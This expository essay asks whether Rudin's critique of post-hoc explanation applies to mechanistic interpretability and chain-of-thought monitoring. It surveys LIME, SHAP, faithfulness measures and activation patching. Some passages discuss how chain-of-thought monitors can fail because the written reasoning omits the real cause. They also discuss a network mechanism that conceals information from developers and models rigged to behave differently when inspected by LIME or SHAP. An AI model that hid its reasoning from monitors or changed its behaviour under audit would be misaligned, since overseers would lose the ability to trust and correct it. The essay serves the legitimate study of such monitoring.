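# Whether the critique of post-hoc explanation applies to mechanistic interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring

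## Background: opaque models and three senses of "post-hoc"

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour produced by a method applied after training. Insurers, lenders and others use such explanations because their models are often too complicated to follow directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that these explanations can mislead, and that high-stakes decisions should rest on models a person can understand without a separate explainer.

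The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models, have a version of the same problem. Nobody can directly see how a large language model works, and part of the effort to keep such models safe depends on two ways of finding out. One is mechanistic interpretability, which means analyzing the network's internals. The other is reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers. Whether Rudin's critique applies to either depends partly on what "post-hoc" means, and people in the field use the term in at least three ways.

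### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as a loan application or a passage of text, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies and adds numbers to produce a new list, and the last layer produces the output. Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm then makes small changes to them, over many examples, to improve the outputs by some chosen measure. A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, and it can have many billions of weights. Engineers don't pick the values of these weights. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

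Whoever owns a model can look up every number in it and still not understand how it works. Rudin separates black boxes that are proprietary from those that are too complicated for any human to comprehend. A frontier model is often both, and publishing its weights would remove only the secrecy. A single weight means nothing apart from the others it combines with. Individual neurons do not match concepts neatly either. Barez and colleagues describe how one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. Good outputs do not show how a network works, because two networks can behave identically in every test while one relies on a pattern that will hold up in new situations and the other on a shortcut that will not.

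The weights stay fixed after training, but each input produces its own intermediate values. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. In a language model, a position is a place in the text. Researchers record activations, and sometimes overwrite them, to study a network as it runs.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's computation from its weights and activations. It is often compared to working out a program's logic from its compiled version. The typical result is a circuit, a subset of the network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Barez and colleagues require a mechanistic analysis to examine the network's internals, not only its inputs and outputs, and to support causal claims by intervention. In an intervention, researchers switch a component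 off, or paste in an activation from a different input, and observe the effect on the output.

Chain of thought began as a way to get better answers, because models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why this text can be part of the model's reasoning and not just commentary on it. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, in which information flows from earlier layers to later ones. A transformer can get a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it as text and reading it in again. Any sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

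In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system, commonly a second language model, reads the reasoning text along with other evidence and flags signs of misbehaviour so that developers can block or review an action. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes this arrangement as typical and reports that several properties it relies on are weakening.

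### Three meanings of one word

"Post-hoc" most often means "after training". *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) defines post-hoc explanations as ones computed after training, and contrasts them with intrinsic explanations, which emerge from a constraint built into the model. A decision tree is the classic intrinsic case, since the path through the tree is the explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is post-hoc by this definition, because researchers generally start from a network that somebody else trained for another purpose. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classes it as "post-hoc, model-specific". *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-authored, lists it with the older explanation tools and chain-of-thought explanations.

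Chains of thought are harder to classify than they look. Training shapes a reasoning model's text, so developers don't have to add a separate explainer afterwards. But Korbak and colleagues note that this training mostly rewards the final answer and leaves the text unsupervised. Developers did not design the text to describe anything accurately, and people only later began using it as an explanation.

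Other authors use "post-hoc" for an explanation that comes from outside the model's computation. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, reserve the term for external explainer tools and put mechanistic interpretability in a separate category. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that an external method may yield a just-so story that happens to match the network on some range of inputs, whereas mechanistic work aims to uncover structure already present in the network. The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), accordingly defines a valid mechanistic explanation as one that refers to real entities within the model, identifies a step-by-step causal chain and makes falsifiable predictions.

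Mechanistic research may or may not meet that standard. If a researcher switches off a handful of components in a language model and the model stops completing a certain kind of sentence correctly, the components and the effect both belong to the model, and only the description of what the components do comes from outside. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a separately trained network that rewrites the model's activations in more readable terms. It reproduces them with some error, so an explanation in its terms is partly an explanation of the autoencoder. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, objects that post-hoc methods in general, including mechanistic tools, rely on auxiliary approximations instead of the model's native computation, though it allows that interventions on internal components partly mitigate the problem. Reverse engineering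 normally comes after training, but methods differ in how far they stand outside the model's computation.

"Post-hoc" also has an everyday sense, in which an explanation is produced after the answer. A manager who hires on a hunch and then finds respectable reasons for it gives a post-hoc explanation in this sense. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a machine counterpart, in which a separate text generator learns from example explanations and then produces justifications for a model's decisions. The generator learns what a good justification looks like, but nothing in its training ties the justification to how the model reached its decision.

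A chain of thought is not post-hoc in this everyday sense, since the model writes it before the answer, but that order doesn't ensure that the text explains the answer. The answer can be fixed in the network's activations before the text is finished, and the written steps may then have little to do with the result. The text can also be partly right but omit the consideration that determined the answer. Korbak and colleagues call chains of thought incomplete representations of the model's reasoning, and they distinguish tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its steps from tasks where it merely tends to write them. The working-memory argument covers only the first kind, and even there some of the relevant reasoning may happen outside the text. One check they discuss is to alter the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

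### Agreement, faithfulness and plausibility

None of this settles whether an explanation is correct. The oldest kind of check applies to surrogates, which are simpler models built to imitate an opaque model and be read in its place. Output agreement, which much of the literature calls fidelity, is how often a surrogate, or any other explanation that yields predictions, gives the same outputs as the model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) defines it as 1 − L(E, B), where B is the opaque model, E is the explanation, and L is E's average error in reproducing B's outputs. If an error counts as 1 and a match as 0, a fidelity of 0.9 means that the two agree in nine cases out of ten. The average covers only cases that occur in the data, so a combination of inputs that never occurs there has no effect on the score.

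Most later work has adopted Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. "Reasoning process" is vague, but a narrower definition can be tested by experiment. On that definition, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced the output. Researchers can test this by intervening on the computation and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

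Jacovi and Goldberg want faithfulness measured without human judgement, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do their jobs does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights supposedly important words in a text, but in fact picks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though every highlight is meaningless. They also describe a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, which they think may be the worst outcome of all.

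Jacovi and Goldberg make two further points against the critics of post-hoc methods. First, every explanation simplifies, so a determined opponent can always find an input on which it goes wrong. They therefore want faithfulness measured by degree, according to whether an explanation is faithful enough for the given task and inputs. Second, they hold supposedly interpretable-by-design models to the same tests as everything else, because someone still has to verify that they are interpretable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, but adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation, since otherwise almost anything would pass.

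### A loan model and its surrogate

A hypothetical lender illustrates how widely these measures can differ. The lender's model approves applicants with postcodes in the north of a city and refuses those in the south, without using income. An auditor who cannot read the model fits a surrogate to 1,000 past decisions and gets a simple rule: approve anyone who earns more than £30,000. Every past applicant from the north earned more than that and every one from the south earned less, so the surrogate agrees with the model on all 1,000 decisions. The rule is also plausible, since people expect lenders to consider income.

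If we change only the postcode of an applicant from the north who earns £45,000, the model's output changes from approval to refusal, but the surrogate's stays the same because the income hasn't changed. If we instead lower the income to £20,000 and keep the northern postcode, the surrogate's output changes and the model's doesn't. So the surrogate is unfaithful despite perfect output agreement on past applicants, and testing it on another 10,000 with the same pattern of postcodes and incomes would not have revealed this.

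The surrogate's income rule works well for predicting decisions about people like the past applicants. It fails when the auditor asks whether the lender discriminates by neighbourhood, or when well-paid people start moving south.

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the general point with almost the same construction. Their example has two variables, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The black box outputs 1 when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ is at least zero. The explanation has zero error but depends on the wrong variable. Variables in real data are seldom exactly equal, but *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that they are often correlated, and that explanation models therefore often depend on different variables from the original model.

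They also tested this on people. From court records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail, they built a model that used race and gender to predict who would flee or reoffend. They then generated an explanation that left out both and instead cited earlier time in jail and missed court dates. It agreed with the model on 98.2% of the test cases. Of the law students who saw this explanation, 88% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model itself. Another explanation, which included race and gender, agreed with the model on 98.9% of cases, but only 10% of the students who saw it said they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The study split 41 participants among four conditions, so each percentage is based on roughly ten people and the exact figures deserve little weight. The gap in trust is still very large, and it could not be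 seen from how often each explanation agreed with the model.

Changing the postcode is an intervention on the input, and it distinguishes the two rules because they use different inputs. Input changes can't always distinguish two methods. One program can double a number by multiplying it by two, and another by adding it to itself. Their outputs match on every input, so finding out which is running requires opening the program and changing an intermediate value. A surrogate fitted to outputs doesn't give access to the original model's intermediate values. Mechanistic interpretability gives that kind of access to a neural network, and editing a chain of thought gives something similar for the written part of the reasoning.

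Do mechanistic interpretability and chain-of-thought monitoring avoid the faults of surrogate explanations, or inherit them in a less visible form? The answer matters more if there is no alternative to these methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but concede that large language models have no known interpretable-by-design formulation and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. If they are right, frontier safety may have to rely on such methods even if they have these faults.

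## What the critique of post-hoc explanation claims

Rudin argues that no explanation can match a complicated model on every input. An explanation that did would be the model itself, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs. Its users can't tell which ones, so they can't safely trust either the explanation or the model. She concludes that high-stakes decisions should instead rest on interpretable models, which she says are often just as accurate.

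Her example is a surrogate that agrees with a black box on 90% of cases, so a tenth of its explanations are incorrect. A defendant or loan applicant who receives a single explanation doesn't know whether it is one of the incorrect ones.

### Does an explanation have to be wrong somewhere?

Some developers of explanation methods accept part of this critique. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, a popular method that explains a single prediction by fitting a small surrogate model around it. They concede that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

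However, a description can be exact without being the model. Suppose a network with millions of weights has learned to sort lists of numbers by swapping neighbours that are out of order until none remain. That sentence describes the network's algorithm exactly without mentioning any weights. Rudin's reply is that such a network would count as interpretable and people could use the short description in its place. But someone would first have to find the description by studying the trained network, so her premise doesn't rule out post-hoc understanding. It implies only that where such understanding is complete, the network was doing something simple enough to state.

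An explanation can also be incomplete and still answer a limited set of questions exactly. Rudin describes a lender whose model refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of perhaps hundreds of conditions, such as a recent delinquency combined with a high percentage of delinquent accounts. An applicant who meets that condition can be given it as her explanation. It is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, although it doesn't explain how the model treats anyone else. Rudin presents this as a merit of models built from such rules, and a neural network may not contain rules this simple.

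The 90% figure is also less damning if users know where the errors are. If a lender knows that a surrogate fails only for self-employed applicants, it can still use the surrogate for everyone else. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts Californian house prices. The surrogate reproduced about 65% of the variation in the network's predictions in the middle and high income ranges, but only 29% in the lowest tenth. Someone who saw only the overall score would miss this difference, but anyone able to run the network on new inputs could discover it. So the claim that users can't tell where an explanation fails is convincing when the user is a defendant in court, but weaker when the user is an auditor or developer with full access to the model.

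The critique depends a good deal on how explanation methods perform in practice. Critics have raised five main objections. The first is that an explanation loses something important by simplifying. The second is that it can match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. The third is that different methods explain the same prediction differently, and the fourth is that some explanations barely change when the model does. The fifth is that people who see an explanation may trust a model they ought to reject.

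### How LIME works, and where it can go wrong

A program might sort posts from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". To explain how it classified one post, LIME lists the words in the post, makes thousands of copies with random words deleted, and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model to the results, using only a handful of the words. Each word in this model adds or subtracts a fixed amount, called its weight. The explanation consists of these words and their weights.

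In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

while using at most K words. Here f is the classifier, z is an altered copy of the post, and z′ is the list of words left in that copy. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original post x grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. Copies that closely resemble the original therefore count for most, and g only has to match the classifier near the post in question.

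Post-hoc explanation can reveal flaws that a test of accuracy misses. LIME, a post-hoc method, showed that a classifier of posts about religion relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The classifier had 94% accuracy on posts held back from training, so it could have seemed trustworthy without this check. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

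All five faults can arise in this procedure, though not equally. The linear model introduces approximation. It assigns each word a fixed amount, so it cannot express the effect of two words that matter only in combination, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a classifier may be too non-linear for a faithful explanation even close to the input. The choice of vocabulary also limits what LIME can explain. For images, LIME reports which patches count towards the answer, so it cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". LIME can also give the wrong reasons, because it uses only the classifier's outputs and describes them in words or patches that the classifier may not use internally.

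Non-uniqueness arises because LIME's explanations depend on the choice of K, σ and distance measure, and on random deletions. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, a 2019 study of LIME, identifies this random sampling as one source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. LIME is less prone to insensitivity because it fits its surrogate to the model's answers. But it divides images into patches of similar pixels before it runs the classifier, so the highlighted area may follow an object's outline whatever the classifier is doing. LIME can also give false reassurance, because posts with random words missing don't look like real posts, and a model can behave well on the altered posts but badly on real ones.

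### Approximation and wrong reasons

Eshbaugh gives an example of what approximation can lose. A linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the outputs of a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in real costs, but the surrogate accounted for only 67%, less than the 78% achieved by an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate matched most of the network's behaviour but missed what made the network more accurate than a simple model, so an auditor would learn little from it about that advantage.

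LIME has done better in some tests. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to classifiers of book and DVD reviews. They had limited each classifier to ten words per decision, so they knew which words it used. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence for LIME on simple models, but nobody has such a list of correct answers for a large neural network.

Rudin's main example of an explanation that gives the wrong reasons comes from the dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. The fitted model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin, following criminologists who had criticised the analysis, thinks this inference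 was mistaken. COMPAS appears to be non-linear. If a score depends on age along a curve, a straight-line model will fit it badly in places, and race may seem to account for some of the misfit because it is correlated with age and criminal history. She concludes that COMPAS may well depend on race only through those correlations.

Her account is one side of a long argument, and it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Whether its errors fall more heavily on Black defendants is a separate question, which can be studied from scores and outcomes without a surrogate. But she is right that a surrogate's use of race is poor evidence that the original uses race. The surrogate may use race when COMPAS does not, which would be the reverse of the problem in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, where an explanation hid a model's use of race. The direct test would be to change only a defendant's race and recompute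 the score, but outsiders can't do this while the formula is secret.

### What feature attribution can't show

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number, such as a LIME weight, for its contribution to a prediction. SHAP, another popular method, takes the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output over a set of reference cases, usually the training data, and divides that difference among the features. To find each feature's share, it adds the features one at a time and averages the change in output when that feature is added, over all possible orders. Integrated Gradients does something similar by adding up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input.

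People often read feature attributions as answers to "what if" questions. In one analysis of clinical trials, researchers took near-zero SHAP values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such readings can be no better than random guessing. The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model.

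Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives an applicant a score of 0.7, and its average score over the reference cases is 0.5. Completeness requires income's attribution to equal the difference, +0.2. But near the applicant's income, the score could rise or fall as income increases, as long as scores elsewhere keep the average at 0.5. The attribution is +0.2 either way, so the applicant can't tell from it whether a pay rise would raise the score.

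Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. A sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model with any given combination of behaviour near the input and attribution value. If a rule uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours a model has, its sensitivity is how often it detects the second behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is how often it correctly reports the first, each measured on the least favourable model. They prove that specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity for every such rule, so none does better than a coin flip. The result requires that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood of the input and that the model class include simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do.

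Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem covers the worst case, so they also tested explanation methods on real networks. They trained ten networks on each of several standard datasets and checked how well the methods could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler methods, including LIME, could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

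Some questions have reliable answers. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, correctly shows whether a small enough change will matter. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. Attributing outputs to groups of features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attribution fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but it has a positive result for attributions to whole groups.

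### Non-uniqueness

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which a past bankruptcy counted towards refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

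The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on two tables of data, a collection of news articles and a set of images. They measured how often two methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order, and agreed on whether each feature raised or lowered the output. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked patches very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.90, but Integrated Gradients and a related method had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels.

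Some of this disagreement is harmless. LIME estimates the slope of a local surrogate and SHAP divides up a difference from an average, so both can be correct about what they measure. But people want to know something else, such as why the bank refused the loan, and have no good way to choose between the explanations. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses indicated that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explainers agree about them. That would remove the conflict, but the explanations could still be wrong.

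### Insensitivity to the model

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until nothing learned remained. If a map describes the trained network, it should change a great deal during this process.

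Maps from some methods did change, including those from plain gradients. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output's sensitivity back to the pixels and discards negative values along the way, hardly changed. Integrated Gradients was in between: the numbers behind its maps lost their original pattern of positive and negative values almost as soon as the randomisation began, but a person looking at the picture could still make out the bird. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images and did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit.

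One reason may be that these methods partly recover the input image. Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which marks outlines without using a trained network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. A map that follows a bird's outline looks sensible to a person whether or not the network uses that outline.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the sanity checks' results depend on the task. When each picture contains one object, a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight that object. Guided Backpropagation passed the checks when the study used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Its earlier failure therefore doesn't prove that it is always insensitive to the model, but it does show that on ordinary pictures a user could look at the map and not notice that the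 network had learned nothing.

The same weakness affects methods for studying a network's internals. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes predicted such properties about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones. Researchers have since run similar tests on sparse autoencoders.

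Even a saliency map that depends on the model can omit most of what a user wants to know. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, because they show which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses it. She adds that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which makes the method and the model look better than they are.

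### False reassurance

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that the owner of a biased model can hide the bias from both methods. LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, which tend to look different from real ones. The owner can therefore build a model that discriminates on real cases but switches to an unbiased rule when an input looks artificial, so that the explanation describes the unbiased rule. *SHLIME* (2025) is one attempt at a defence. The attack requires a dishonest owner, so it doesn't show how often LIME or SHAP would mislead people about an honestly built model.

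An explanation can also reassure people without being fabricated. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study, one explanation omitted race and gender, which the law students thought a model should ignore, but also omitted the two factors they most wanted it to use. Even so, 70% of those who saw it trusted the model. The researchers had told all participants beforehand that the explanations showed only correlations. They also gave six other participants an interactive tool for exploring different explanations, which let them ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, although six people are too few to establish much.

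Explanations can also reduce misplaced trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, stood in snow. It learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

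The two experiments are compatible, because in each case people responded to what the explanation showed them. But a warning is easier to check than a reassurance. Someone who sees highlighted snow can edit it out of the photograph and see whether the answer changes. A reader whose explanation doesn't mention race has no particular reason to test whether race affected the answer.

### Are interpretable models as accurate?

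Rudin says that people usually don't have to accept these faults to get accurate predictions, at least when the data are structured and have naturally meaningful features, as in a table of ages, debts and past arrests. On such data she reports little difference in performance between complex and simple methods once someone has prepared the data well.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model from CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of those inputs, more than half of the forms will contain a mistake.

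CORELS finds the list that minimises

(fraction of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. This kind of search can be extremely slow, which is one reason people use black-box models, but CORELS finished in under a minute on the Florida data.

Two other cases support the claim. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models to find and correct faults in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition asking entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the black boxes and the interpretable models, and an interpretable model won FICO's recognition prize.

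Her theoretical reason concerns what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict about equally well on a given dataset. She hypothesizes that with limited data this set may be very large and varied, in which case it probably contains a simple model. An expert can then choose the most readable model in the set and deploy it. Having many explanations of one deployed model doesn't offer the same advantage, because that model made its decision in a particular way and the explanations may conflict about it.

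Much of the evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and she limits the claim herself. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and sound, where the raw data are pixels or audio samples, and that deep networks have made major gains there. But she points to an interpretable network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from its training images, and that was about as accurate as the black boxes it was built from. Text is also raw data, and none of her evidence measures how much performance a language model would lose if it were made interpretable.

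Building a model to be interpretable doesn't guarantee success either. Madsen and colleagues give the example of attention, which computes a weighted sum whose weights seem to show which words matter. In the models they discuss, an opaque part of the network mixes information between words before attention is applied, so a large weight may not mean that the word at that position was important. They also observe that many firms have no staff who could build a custom interpretable model.

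Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, tightens the stronger rule by requiring the deployer to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. Failing to find such a model would not be proof, and she and her co-authors expect that black boxes would rarely qualify.

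### Explanations as idealisations

In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) defends post-hoc methods on philosophical grounds, accepting that their explanations are inaccurate but denying that this makes them worthless. Scientists often learn from idealisations, which are deliberate simplifications such as a frictionless surface, and Oh applies this idea to machine learning. A perfectly accurate account of a complex network would be as hard to understand as the network, so any usable account contains some falsehood. Oh argues that such an account can still provide understanding if people state its limits and test its predictions. Oh also argues, against Rudin, that an interpretable model simplifies the world much as an explanation simplifies a model, so it seems inconsistent to accept the first and reject the second.

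The comparison is imperfect. An interpretable model's rule for granting loans is the real reason for its decisions, however crudely it measures creditworthiness, but a surrogate's rule may play no part in the decisions it is used to explain. The defence also depends on users knowing roughly where an explanation departs from the truth, and Rudin says they don't. Physicists know that a frictionless surface leaves out friction and can work out when that matters, but someone reading a LIME explanation usually has no equivalent knowledge.

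Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes. Researchers trained networks on images of pancreatic tissue and used post-hoc methods to see which regions influenced the predictions. This led them to suspect that fat cells lay unusually close to islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones. They then measured the distances and found a significant association after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. The explanation was useful, but the finding rests on the measurements and would hold even if the explanation had misdescribed the network. People who want to know whether a network is safe can't bypass it in this way, because their question is about the network itself. Oh's defence doesn't cover generative models or include a measure of how accurate an explanation has to be.

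Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a network would have a further limit. They call an explanation a "model of a model", a term borrowed from the philosopher Will Fleisher. Scientists check whether the network is reliable by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and whether the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the network. Neither comparison shows that the network reaches its answer in the way the world produces the outcome. For example, a network might predict a disease perfectly from a harmless by-product of it. A faithful explanation would correctly identify the by-product, but a reader who concluded that the by-product caused the disease would be wrong.

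Improving the network or the explanation doesn't close this gap. Oh and Jin think an explanation can suggest how something might work, but showing how it does work takes independent theory or experiments on the thing itself. They apply this to mechanistic interpretability too, because an account of a circuit, though more informative than a feature attribution, is still only about the network. For many safety questions that would be enough. If a network contains a mechanism for concealing information from its developers, the developers need to know about it whether or not it resembles anything outside the network. But they would first need good evidence that the account was faithful, and Oh and Jin assume faithfulness for the sake of argument.

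## Circuits tested by intervention

Researchers can defend mechanistic interpretability against the critique in a way that they can't defend LIME and SHAP, because a circuit consists of parts of the network itself rather than a second, surrogate model. If they think that certain parts do a certain job, they can change those parts and see whether the output changes as they predicted. If it doesn't, their account is wrong, even if it looked convincing.

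Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make the philosophical case for this approach. They agree with Rudin that ordinary explanation methods give too little detail to show what a black box is doing. They propose studying the box more thoroughly, as biologists study an organism. In their view, researchers should break a behaviour into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the network, and work out how the parts produce the behaviour together.

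Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Researchers had not predicted this from ordinary testing, and a saliency map that highlighted the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who studied the network's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects and labels.

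Kästner and Crook conclude that safety requires an account of how a whole system works, since nobody can test it on every possible input. They accept that producing such an account takes far more time and labour than running an explanation tool. The CLIP example supports a more modest conclusion, because knowing about one kind of neuron was enough to predict one kind of mistake. How complete these accounts can be and how far to trust them depend on what researchers have found in particular networks.

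### Activation patching

Much of the evidence for circuits comes from activation patching, which replaces the activation of one component of a network with the value it would have had on a different input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses the example of finding which parts of a language model supply the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. We run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save one component's activation. We then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite that component's activation with the saved one, and let the rest of the network run as usual. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling the location. If it still answers "Rome", either the component doesn't matter or other components make up for the change.

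Researchers usually call the input they want to explain "clean" and the altered one "corrupted". Copying a component's clean activation into the corrupted run shows whether the component is enough to restore the original answer, while copying its corrupted activation into the clean run shows whether the original answer depends on the component.

An intervention often shifts a model's probabilities too little to change its top answer, so researchers measure the change in its confidence by comparing the logits of two possible next words. A logit is the score the model gives each possible next word, and the difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

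Ablation, a related technique, removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the component's activation to zero. But zero may be abnormal for that component, and later parts of the network may rely on its usual value. Mean ablation therefore substitutes the component's average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation substitutes its activation on another input, so it is the same operation as patching.

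### A network that adds on a clock

The most complete success so far involves a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 = 7, as on a clock with 113 hours. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training. At first it only memorised them, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get the other pairs right, with close to 100% accuracy.

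The researchers found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents this angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

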